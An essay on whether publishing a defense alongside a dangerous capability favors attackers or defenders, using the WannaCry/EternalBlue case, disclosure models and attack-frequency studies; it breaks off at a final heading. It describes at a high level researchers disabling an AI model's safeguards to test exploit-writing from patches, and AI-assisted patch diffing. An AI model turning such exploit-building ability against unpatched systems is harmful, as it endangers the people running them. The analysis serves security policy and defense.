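# Does releasing a defense alongside a dangerous capability help attackers more than defenders?

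## How a defense can help attackers

People who make a dangerous capability public often release a defense along with it. A researcher who announces a flaw in a program usually waits until the program's maker has a fix ready. A company that builds an AI model able to find such flaws may let the makers of important software use it before anyone else. Both hope that defenders will gain more than attackers. But a defense protects only those who adopt it, which takes time, and it may give attackers information they did not have. Computer security has a long record of both effects, because the dates of fixes and attacks are usually known.

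### The WannaCry attack

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch, or software fix, for a vulnerability in the part of Windows that computers use to share files over a network. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already written an exploit, a working program that uses the vulnerability, under the name EternalBlue. Arkansas Online reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the vulnerability only after learning that others had obtained the exploit.

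Until March 14 the vulnerability was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainer either did not know about it or had not fixed it. The patch made it an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that not every system has installed. The NSA's warning resembled the first step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, which has long handled such reports, also counts informing the public as part of the process. The NSA fell short on that part, since officials did not tell the public how severe the vulnerability was, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, which relays Washington Post reporting. Owners of Windows computers could install the patch, but they did not know, as the NSA did, how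 valuable the flaw was to an attacker.

A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other stolen tools. *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dates the leak to April 14, while an FBI affidavit that the US Justice Department later released dates it to April 15. Microsoft promptly reviewed the tools and listed twelve exploits in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017). Existing updates already addressed nine of them, including EternalBlue, so in principle defenders were a month ahead. The other three did not work on supported versions of Windows.

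The WannaCry attack came on May 12. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval between the patch and the attack at 59 days. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks the files on a computer and demands payment. It used the EternalBlue vulnerability to spread on its own from one computer to the next, and it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

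The Justice Department's affidavit allows a rough comparison of WannaCry with and without the exploit. The same people had already released two earlier versions, one in February and another in March and April, that were nearly identical to the May version except in how they spread. The earlier versions needed stolen passwords, moved only within a network the attackers had already entered, and had few victims. With the exploit added, the program could reach any unpatched computer that accepted the right kind of connection.

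The patch was available throughout the attack, and the damage occurred during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given system. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers the attack's effects on England's National Health Service (NHS), gives the best account of why that gap stayed open. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and infected 603 other NHS organizations, mostly family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had asked trusts on March 17 and again on April 28 to install the patch, but it could not order them to. The Department of Health had no formal means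 of checking whether they had installed it.

Other machines had no patch to install. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and some scanners had XP built into them, so only the scanner's vendor could update it. Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have kept the infection out of organizations whether or not they had installed patches. Luckily, a researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program on the evening of May 12, which limited the damage by stopping the program from locking more machines. By the evening of May 14, when the emergency was widely known, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches.

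WannaCry is strong evidence that a defense can fail when people are slow to adopt it. It is much weaker evidence that attackers learn what to attack from a patch, because these attackers could start from the NSA's leaked exploit. The FBI found that one suspect visited Microsoft's technical website on many days from March 23 onward, but could not establish which pages the suspect read.

### Who must act before a defense protects anyone

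Defenses differ a good deal in how many people have to do something before they work.

With a patch, the maker writes the fix and then the owner of each system has to install it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, note that installing a fixed version is the only response that removes a vulnerability completely without removing functions as well. They also list respectable reasons for delay. An organization may have to test the patch, wait for a scheduled outage, or first update other software that depends on the program. Some software shortens the chain. The Firefox browser downloads its own fixes and needs only a restart, and a company that runs an online service can repair it for all users at once. At the other end are the NHS scanners, whose owners could not act even if they wanted to. (How quickly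 patches spread in practice is a matter for measurement, and the figures vary widely.)

A detector recognizes attacks or, for AI, machine-generated content. Microsoft reported in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that it updated Windows Defender, its antivirus program, to recognize the WannaCry ransomware on the day of the attack. The update came after the first victims had lost their files, and it could help only people who already ran the program and received the new version. A detector also doesn't fix the vulnerability, and in many settings someone must notice the alarm and respond to it.

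Safeguards built into a product require the least effort from users. An AI model that refuses to write exploits protects even people who have never heard of it, as long as the developer builds the refusal well and keeps it switched on. Xiao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, found that models the company already offered to the public could build exploits from patches once the researchers turned the safeguards off. Anthropic controlled the safeguards meant to keep attackers from using that ability. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, anyone with a copy controls the safeguards.

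Defender-first access means giving a capability to selected defenders before it is widely available. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes how software vendors used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, to fix their products while the public had no access to it. Of the four approaches, this one depends on the most steps. The developer has to choose the right defenders, who have to find the flaws and write patches, and then everyone else has to install them. A vendor's head start does little for a hospital that takes two months to install a patch. Services that the vendor runs itself are an exception, because customers don't have to install anything.

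### Ways a defense can backfire

A defense helps attackers most directly by revealing the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to see which part changed, a technique security researchers call patch diffing. Xiao and colleagues describe the patch as "a roadmap to the bug". The comparison used to be slow work for specialists, which gave owners time to install the update, but AI models can now do much of it quickly. Open-source projects often write their fixes in public, which can expose a flaw even before the update is released. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was visible in the source code for a median of 19 days before users could install the fixed release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's view that AI agents able to turn such public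 clues into working exploits are making traditional disclosure embargoes less effective. How much a patch gives away depends on what attackers already know. After the Shadow Brokers' leak, for example, attackers could learn little more about EternalBlue from the March patch.

Attackers who can obtain a detector or query a safeguard can also test attacks against it in private and use only those that get through. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, the February version of WannaCry had almost no features for evading antivirus software, and later versions had more. Its developers may have tested their work against antivirus products, though this does not prove that they did. It is also hard to restrict a defensive tool to defenders. In 2013, someone using an alias that the FBI ties to the same group registered with Rapid7, a company that makes software security staff use to test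 their own networks. Rapid7 cut off connections from North Korean addresses, but a later connection from a different address succeeded.

A defense also burdens the people who must apply it. NHS Digital issued 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, so the request to install the EternalBlue patch had to compete with many others. The load has since grown. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. These totals overstate what any one organization faces, since none runs all the affected software, but in May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was already telling organizations to prepare for a surge in patches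 (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). In November outages struck Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, which Hendrix and Faler take as a sign that rushed patches are breaking things. If they are right, administrators have good reason to test patches before installing them, even though the delay leaves the patch gap open.

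A defense or a defensive purpose can justify releasing a dangerous capability that would otherwise have been withheld. On May 9, 2017, three days before WannaCry, the security firm RiskSense published code that it had reverse-engineered from EternalBlue. RiskSense said the code was meant to let professional testers check, with their clients' consent, whether systems still lacked the patch. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, the security company BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's creators had likely copied at least part of this code. The FBI also recorded visits from a North Korean address to the blog of the RiskSense researcher who had described the work, including on May 10, 11 and 12.

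The harm added by the RiskSense release is hard to estimate. EternalBlue itself had been public for more than three weeks, so the attackers would probably have had the essential knowledge anyway. Without the release, though, they might have needed longer to make the exploit work, and more owners would have installed the patch in that time. The benefit to defenders was probably small as well, since testers had only three days to use the tool before the attack.

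### Two questions and three options

The RiskSense case depends on the difference between whether adding a defense helps once a capability has been released and whether having a defense justifies releasing the capability at all. People often treat a yes to the first question as though it settled the second.

The three options are to withhold the capability, release it alone, or release it with a defense. *W*, *R* and *D* are the expected harms of these options, in that order. The defense helps after release if *D* is smaller than *R*, but it justifies the release only if *D* is smaller than *W*. In an invented example, *W* is 10, *R* is 100 and *D* is 40. The defense then prevents 60% of the harm from release, but releasing the capability with it still does four times as much harm as withholding the capability. If *W* were 60, because attackers were about to discover the capability themselves,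 releasing it with the same defense would be the better choice.

The history of EternalBlue includes something close to all three. The NSA withheld it for years, which kept the flaw from the public but left every affected Windows computer open to anyone else who found the flaw or stole the exploit. Eventually someone stole it. Microsoft concluded that governments should report vulnerabilities to vendors instead of stockpiling them, and compared the theft to the loss of Tomahawk missiles. So *W* is not zero, and it may rise the longer a secret has to be kept. For people who still ran Windows XP, the leak in April was a release with no patch. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without a specific remedy can give an adversary the advantage until there is one. For owners of supported versions, the exploit and the patch were both available, and their protection depended on whether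 they had installed the patch.

The decision also depends on who is making it. Once the Shadow Brokers had published, Microsoft could no longer choose *W* and could only usefully offer defenders more help. RiskSense still had a choice about its own code, as does an AI company with an unreleased model. There are also options between releasing everything and withholding everything. CERT/CC observes that disputes over disclosure tend to concern its timing, the amount of detail and the audience. For example, a vendor can ship a patch and describe the danger in general terms without anyone publishing an exploit. Researchers who favor early publication also make a serious argument that a vendor without a deadline may leave the flaw unfixed, in which case secrecy does not protect people already under attack.

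## What theory says about when disclosure favors defense

Nobody can observe both *W* and *D* for the same flaw, because its finder either publishes it or doesn't. Theorists have therefore used models to try to work out which features of a case make one harm larger than the other. Most of these models predate AI that could find flaws or write exploits, and some were about terrorism or text generators rather than software. Even so, they depend on much the same quantities: how soon attackers would have learned of the flaw anyway, and how much defenders do once they hear of it.

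### When secrecy protects a system

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military view is that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to explain when each view is right. He classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. In the Open Source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while in the Military case it helps attackers a lot and defenders little. Information Sharing covers disclosures that help both sides a lot, and Public Domain covers those that help neither side much.

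Whether disclosure favors defense depends largely on how often an attacker can try. A hidden defense works best against someone meeting it for the first time, and an army attacking a base may not get a second attempt. Attackers can probe mass-market software, firewalls and encryption methods as often as they like and learn from each failure. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, already distinguished first-time from repeated attacks and considered how attackers pass on what they learn. According to Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post on the 2004 article, secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

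By this reasoning, keeping a flaw in Windows secret mostly delays attackers, since they can examine Windows for as long as they like. Once a patch is out, they can find the flaw sooner by comparing the patched and unpatched code, which is called patch diffing.

Swire argued that the Open Source view assumes disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defenses, and spreads those defenses to other people. If any of these assumptions is false, secrecy is more useful than Open Source advocates have claimed. Patch diffing undermines the first assumption, because attackers can compare the code before and after a fix to find the flaw. A published fix therefore often belongs in Swire's Information Sharing category, where disclosure helps both sides substantially, and the category alone doesn't determine which side gains more.

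Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody has the authority to put defenses in place. The NHS came close to this description at the time of WannaCry. Publicity may be the best way to reach such defenders, but many of them will not act when nobody is in charge. Swire's argument is therefore good support for making a warning public rather than private, but weaker support for the claim that the warning does more good than harm.

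### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

If a researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet, harm follows only if an attacker finds it too. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, built a model on this point. It has two kinds of finder: "white hats", who report a flaw to the vendor, and "black hats", who exploit it. When a white hat reports the flaw, the vendor publishes a fix and a description together, and attackers then go after systems whose owners have not installed the fix. Call the cost of these public attacks *Cpub*. When a black hat finds the flaw, a small group exploits it privately at a cost of *Cpriv*. Eventually someone notices, the vendor publishes a fix, and the public attacks follow as before. If *p* is the probability that a black hat rediscovers a flaw its finder kept secret, disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only when

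*p* × (*Cpriv* + *Cpub*) > *Cpub*

The left side corresponds to *W*, the harm of withholding, and the right side to *D*, the harm of releasing the flaw with a fix. The condition is hard to meet: *p* has to exceed 91% if private attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones, and 50% if they do the same harm.

Rescorla made several assumptions that favored disclosure, including that black hats make every rediscovery and that patches never introduce new flaws. He then had to estimate *p*. If people find flaws at random from a limited stock, the rate of discovery should fall as the stock shrinks, and the speed of the fall indicates how likely anyone is to find a particular flaw. If the rate doesn't fall, the stock is probably so large that two people seldom find the same flaw.

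The data came from ICAT, NIST's index of published vulnerabilities, as of May 2003. Rescorla found no significant decline in the discovery rate for any of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a decline, with an average of 48.6 months before discovery, or about a 22% chance that a given flaw is found within a year. Rescorla thought this estimate was too high because many programs in the sample were too new to contain old flaws, which made discovery look faster than it was.

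Even if someone eventually finds every flaw, so that *p* is 1, disclosure may not be worthwhile, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Using the pooled estimate and discounting future harm by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by a black hat does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a white hat. At a 12% discount rate, it has to do about 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was so large, because widespread private attacks tend to leak, after about a month by one estimate, while slow patching lets public attacks continue for much longer. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort spent on finding and disclosing flaws.

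Critics disputed the estimate of *p*. Replying on the Bugtraq security mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected to inferring a very low chance of rediscovery from a large stock of flaws and a small number found. On another list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. This uncertainty is a serious weakness because the inequality depends heavily on *p*. If researchers and attackers use similar tools and look in similar places, they are more likely to find the same flaws than random drawing would suggest. The overlap may be even greater when many people search with the same few AI models.

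Rescorla applied this argument only to new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and to flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting. When attackers already have a flaw, disclosure has an immediate benefit. The NSA was in that position once it learned that others had obtained EternalBlue. In effect, *p* was then 1, so there was little reason to stay silent.

Rescorla also considered fixing flaws without announcing them. A vendor that keeps its source code private could include the fix in a routine update and perhaps avoid much of *Cpub*. Open-source projects generally can't do this. Even for private code, Rescorla wasn't sure that a vendor could make an update hard enough to reverse-engineer. AI models that help with patch diffing make this approach even less promising.

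*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result with a game between software vendors, users and a hacker. Users weigh the protection an update offers against the effort of installing it, so some may not patch. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. This fits Rescorla's inequality, since easier searching makes rediscovery more likely. But easy searching does not by itself make disclosure the best policy.

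### Disclosure as a way to make defenders act

Rescorla took the speed of patching as given, but disclosure can also change how quickly people act. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies this effect on vendors. A social planner (a body like CERT/CC that acts in the public interest) gives the vendor a protected period before publishing the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The planner's best response is to shorten the protected period, which pushes the vendor to finish sooner. Users are more willing to install a good patch, but more time does not always produce a better one.

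The deadline works only if the vendor believes the planner will publish when it passes. If no patch exists by then, publishing releases the dangerous information without the defense. The planner accepts that risk in some cases to speed up patches in the rest. The deadline also pushes vendors to write patches but doesn't make users install them. Most of the hospitals hit by WannaCry were running software for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

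Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, considered a wider group of defenders. They asked when a government should publish information that terrorists might use, and modeled this as a game between the two. They distinguished general information, which helps people discover unknown weaknesses, from information about a weakness the government already knows about.

The government decides how much general information to publish, and then both sides search a limited set of targets, the government to defend them and the terrorists to attack them. More information speeds up both searches. By waiting, the terrorists may find a better target, but they have to support their operatives in the meantime and the government keeps removing weaknesses, so at some point they attack the best target they know. If the government searches much faster, the terrorists gain little by waiting and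 rarely hit a valuable target. If the terrorists search much faster, which Shapiro and Siegel considered highly unlikely, any publication is harmful. Between these extremes, publication becomes more attractive as the government's advantage in using the information grows.

Publishing a known weakness makes it more likely that the terrorists learn of the target, and usually less likely that an attack on it succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that publication raises the chance that they know of the target from 50% to 100%. It then reduces the expected harm only if it cuts their chance of success by more than half. If they almost certainly knew already, even a modest improvement in defense is enough to reduce the expected harm. Shapiro and Siegel also found that the case for publishing is stronger when the government has more money and staff to act on the information.

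In one of their examples, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to identify a weakness in a US border-control program, and released the finding together with a fix. The fix would improve the program even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked, and the government was adopting a version of it. In another example, US power companies had long kept no spares for some large transformers, and began to take the problem seriously only after many published articles drew attention to it.

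These cases support the claim that openness can prompt a defense that private warnings do not. Shapiro and Siegel's model is less useful for predicting who will adopt that defense, because it assumes an idealized government that seeks to maximize social welfare and treats officials and the rest of society as a single player. When that player finds a weakness, it can also defend it. In software, one company finds the flaw, another may write the patch, and thousands of owners then decide whether to install it. Defenders can therefore find a flaw first and still be slow to fix it. Shapiro and Siegel recognized part of this problem, noting that private owners spend too little on protection when other people would bear much of the cost of an attack.

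### Why software may be a special case

In 2019, AI researchers argued over whether OpenAI should publish its text-generating model GPT-2, and both sides borrowed ideas from the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that those ideas might not transfer to AI. They listed the factors that decide whether published research does more to cause misuse or to prevent it, leaving aside the other benefits of publishing science.

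Shevlane and Dafoe began with counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without the release. Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe advised considering all potential attackers, since a foreign government may be able to reproduce a result that most criminals cannot. They rejected the common argument that publication does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons that way, every team publishes, so they thought researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Publication helps defenders little if they already know about the danger or could easily have worked out the same defense.

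To use published research, attackers also have to notice it, understand it, and have whatever skills and equipment it leaves out. Publication therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on what the publisher includes. A new scientific idea mainly helps skilled groups that could almost have discovered it themselves, while ready-made exploit code also helps people with very little expertise.

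Defensive knowledge can sometimes help attackers. The design of a detector can help someone evade it, and comparing software before and after a patch (patch diffing) can reveal the flaw that the patch fixes. Offensive knowledge can be of little use to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it in the 1960s would have helped attackers far more than defenders.

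Another factor is whether a good solution exists. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are basic to how the system works. Publishing how to make a virus is more dangerous if nobody can make a vaccine for it, as with HIV. Publication can get more people to work on a solution, but that helps only if a solution is possible.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can change its code once for everyone, whereas locks have to be changed one building at a time. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and apartment buildings use. He acknowledged that no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where fixes are easy to distribute, but the locksmiths' customers had no such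 fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought most of these factors favored disclosure for software. Vendors can often make a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves, because new flaws appear constantly and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. These points make a reasonable case for disclosure once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

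Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. One reason is that much AI misuse exploits social habits. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, which worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. A detector might help, but running one could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computation and flagging ordinary conversations by mistake. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. Grover's developers, who built it to write fake news articles, found that the articles its detector let through were harder to catch afterward. Another reason is that the defenders are often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves,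 so they may learn little from publication.

The reasoning is persuasive for voice fraud, but it depends more on what the attacker exploits than on whether AI is involved. If an AI model finds flaws in Firefox, the browser's developers can patch them. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, releasing such a model raises many of the same issues as disclosing software flaws, except that the model may reveal thousands of flaws at once to anyone who runs it.

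### What cheap exploits change

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before AI models could turn patches into working exploits. A patch can still remove a flaw completely; easier exploit-writing mainly changes who can use the information in the patch. If an AI model can supply the missing expertise, a patch becomes useful to people who couldn't have written the exploit themselves, and the Goldilocks zone widens to include them.

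It also makes slow installation more harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe described patches as easy to spread, which is true of an automatically updated browser but not of the NHS scanners. The case for disclosure in software has therefore weakened since 2020 where installation is slow, but much less where a vendor can update everyone at once.

AI strengthens another part of the case. If attackers can use it to find flaws on their own, counterfactual possession becomes more likely, and keeping quiet protects people for less time. Rescorla's inequality shows the two effects together. Dividing both sides by the total cost gives

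*p* > *Cpub* / (*Cpriv* + *Cpub*)

Rescorla noted that *Cpub* grows when attackers can quickly build malicious programs from disclosures or patches. An increase in *Cpub* raises the right side of the inequality, so disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery, *p*, is higher. AI-assisted searching also raises *p*, and we can't determine from the inequality alone whether *p* or the right side will rise faster.

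### A worked example

An example with invented values shows how much these quantities matter. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 0, and the share of systems still unprotected after *t* days is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *r* is the unpatched tail, the share of systems that never receive the patch, and *h* is the number of days until half of the others have installed it. If *r* is 0.1 and *h* is 30, 55% of systems are still unprotected after 30 days, and that share eventually falls toward 10%.

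Attackers can do nothing until they have an exploit. Adding up the unprotected share for each day from then until day 365 gives the average number of days a system is exposed. That average is about 53 days if attackers get an exploit on day 30, and about 74 days, or 41% more, if they get it on day 1.

Now suppose that the finder keeps the flaw secret and nobody patches it. Attackers discover it independently at a constant yearly rate, *λ*, and can exploit it at once. From then until the end of the year, every system is exposed. The expected exposure is

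365 × [1 − (1 − e^(−*λ*)) / *λ*] days

Disclosure reduces exposure only if *λ*, the yearly rate at which attackers find the flaw, is above a break-even value. If an exploit appears on day 30, that value is about 0.32, which means a 28% chance that attackers find the flaw within the year. If an exploit appears on day 1, it is about 0.48, or a 38% chance.

| Unpatched tail (*r*) | Half of the others patch within (*h*) | Exploit available | Exposure per system | Break-even rate per year |
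|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 days | Day 30 | 53 days | 0.32 |
| 10% | 30 days | Day 1 | 74 days | 0.48 |
| 10% | 5 days | Day 1 | 42 days | 0.25 |
| 2% | 5 days | Day 1 | 13 days | 0.08 |

Faster patching more than makes up for the earlier exploit, but it still leaves 42 days of exposure. About 36 of those days come from the 10% of systems that never receive the patch. Cutting that share to 2% reduces the total to 13 days. In this example, once most owners patch within a week, getting them to patch even faster does little good, and it would be better to reach the owners who don't patch at all.

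Rescorla's pooled data imply a discovery rate of about 0.25 a year, which is below the break-even rate in both cases with 30-day patching. Over one year, secrecy would therefore be better even on the estimate most favorable to disclosure. A longer period favors patching, because attackers become more likely to have found the secret flaw, and they can then attack every system, whereas the patch leaves only a tenth of systems open. Over five years, with the other values unchanged, the break-even rate falls to about 0.05 in both cases.

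Part of that advantage comes from assuming that nobody ever patches the secret flaw, even after attackers start using it. Suppose instead, as Rescorla did, that private attacks reveal the flaw after about a month and the vendor then releases a patch. If attackers discover the flaw, every system is exposed for 30 days, followed by about 75 more days of exposure per system over the next year. Disclosure then reduces exposure only if the chance of eventual rediscovery is above 50% with a day-30 exploit or 71% with a day-1 exploit. At Rescorla's pooled rate, that chance would take almost three years to reach 50% and about five to reach 71%.

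Days of exposure are also an imperfect measure of harm. A flaw known to one careful group usually leads to fewer attacks than one that every criminal can exploit, so the example probably overstates the harm of secrecy. A fast worm does most of its damage within a few days, and that damage depends on how many systems are unprotected when it arrives. With 30-day patching, about a third of systems would still be vulnerable after 59 days, the time between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry.

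AI can raise both the break-even rate and the actual rate of independent discovery. If AI moved the exploit from day 30 to day 1, the break-even rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.48. But if AI also doubled the rate of independent discovery from Rescorla's 0.25 to about 0.5, disclosure would lead to slightly less exposure than permanent secrecy, even within the first year.

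## Whether attacks rise after a flaw or its fix is published

Under Rescorla's inequality, whether disclosure is worthwhile depends largely on how many attacks follow publication, and researchers can count at least some of these. Several teams have compared attacks before and after a flaw or its patch became public. Most found that attackers respond, often within weeks, but their findings are less clear on whether the total number of attacks rises.

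### Decoy computers in 2002 and 2003

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They therefore did not have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic or rely on victims to report them. They picked 328 flaws at random from ICAT, the index Rescorla had used, and looked for attacks on them in recordings from 14 honeypots. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days each, between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period they classed a flaw as secret (not yet public, though some attackers might have known of it), published without a patch, or patched.

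Each secret flaw drew an average of 0.55 attacks per honeypot per day, compared with 0.45 for each published flaw and 0.07 for each patched one. But these were different flaws of different ages, so Arora and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of publishing or patching, using three methods. They estimated the following changes in attacks per honeypot per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
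|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Regression with time trends | Sharp rise, then decline | Fall of about 31 | Spike, then gradual decline |

All three methods suggest that attacks increase when a vendor patches a previously secret flaw, but the strength of the evidence varies. The estimate of 0.25 in the first row has a standard error of 0.20 and comes almost entirely from one interval, November 2002 to January 2003. In that interval, attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 a day to 0.11 while attacks on patched flaws hardly changed, and the method counts the difference as an effect of patching. The average effect over the other seven intervals is about zero. The regression comparing each flaw with itself provides the strongest evidence because its estimate of 0.28 is statistically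 significant.

The spike comes from the regression with time trends. Arora and colleagues did not say how long it lasted, and they could hardly have measured this, because up to four months passed between recordings. They drew the spike as a curve calculated from the regression, but the regression's estimate of the jump at the moment of the patch is only a third as large as its standard error. The curves also predict far more attacks than the honeypots recorded. One shows about 35 attacks a day a full year after publication. It is therefore reasonable to cite the paper for a rise in attacks after a patch, but not for the size or duration of a spike.

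A simpler comparison in the same paper also suggests that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw became public with a patch, compared with 40 days without one. Patch diffing could explain the difference, but the two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways, such as how many people used the software.

The sample was small for such a rare event. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, and only 33 flaws stopped being secret during the study. Honeypots also attract many crude, automated attacks and miss those aimed at a particular organization. An attempt against a decoy does not show that a real system would have been breached. If most owners had already installed the patch, a rise in attempts might have done little damage. Arora and colleagues replied that attackers would have had little reason to try unless they expected many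 owners to be slow to patch.

### Full and limited disclosure

Alerts from real companies' networks avoid some of the problems with decoys. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013) studied alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once (full, or immediate, disclosure) with flaws that went through coordinated, or limited, disclosure. Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws began sooner and reached slightly more clients, but their total volume was slightly lower.

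Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, returned to the question with a fuller analysis, using 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure again made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. This time the total volume of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure.

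These results are compatible because the total number of attacks depends on both how many firms attackers target and how often they target each one. Suppose that after limited disclosure, attackers target 100 firms 30 times each over three months. After full disclosure, they target 120 firms 25 times each over six weeks. Both campaigns total 3,000 attacks, but the second starts faster, reaches more firms and ends sooner.

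In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra argued that attacks ended earlier because attackers give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working. That would mean full disclosure also gets defenders to act sooner. This is plausible, but the alerts recorded attacks, not whether defenders had installed patches. Attackers might also have stopped because they had already broken into the systems they wanted.

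The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when more systems are open. In the earlier worked example with 30-day patching, 81% of systems are open on day 10 and 33% on day 60. An attack on day 10 is about two and a half times as likely to find an open system as one on day 60, unless early publicity makes owners patch faster. Intrusion alerts normally record attempts, so the unchanged volume does not show whether the number of successful attacks changed.

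Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other vulnerabilities. They suggested that attackers may deliberately attack more when security staff are busy. If that still holds, the surge of disclosures in 2026 makes it riskier to publish before a patch is ready.

Every flaw in the comparison eventually became public, so these studies are more useful for deciding how to disclose a flaw than whether to disclose it. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them. A finder may announce a flaw immediately because the vendor has ignored a private report or because attacks have already begun, and such flaws could face more early attacks however they were announced.

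Full disclosure may also bring patches sooner, as Arora, Telang and Xu's deadline model predicts. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. The researchers concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier, and that vendors were quicker to patch flaws disclosed by CERT/CC. Arora and colleagues also cite Telang and Wattal, who found that software companies lost market value when someone announced a vulnerability in their products, which gives vendors a motive to hurry. Together these studies support the claim that publicity leads vendors to patch sooner, but they do not measure whether owners install the patches.

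### Attacks that began before disclosure

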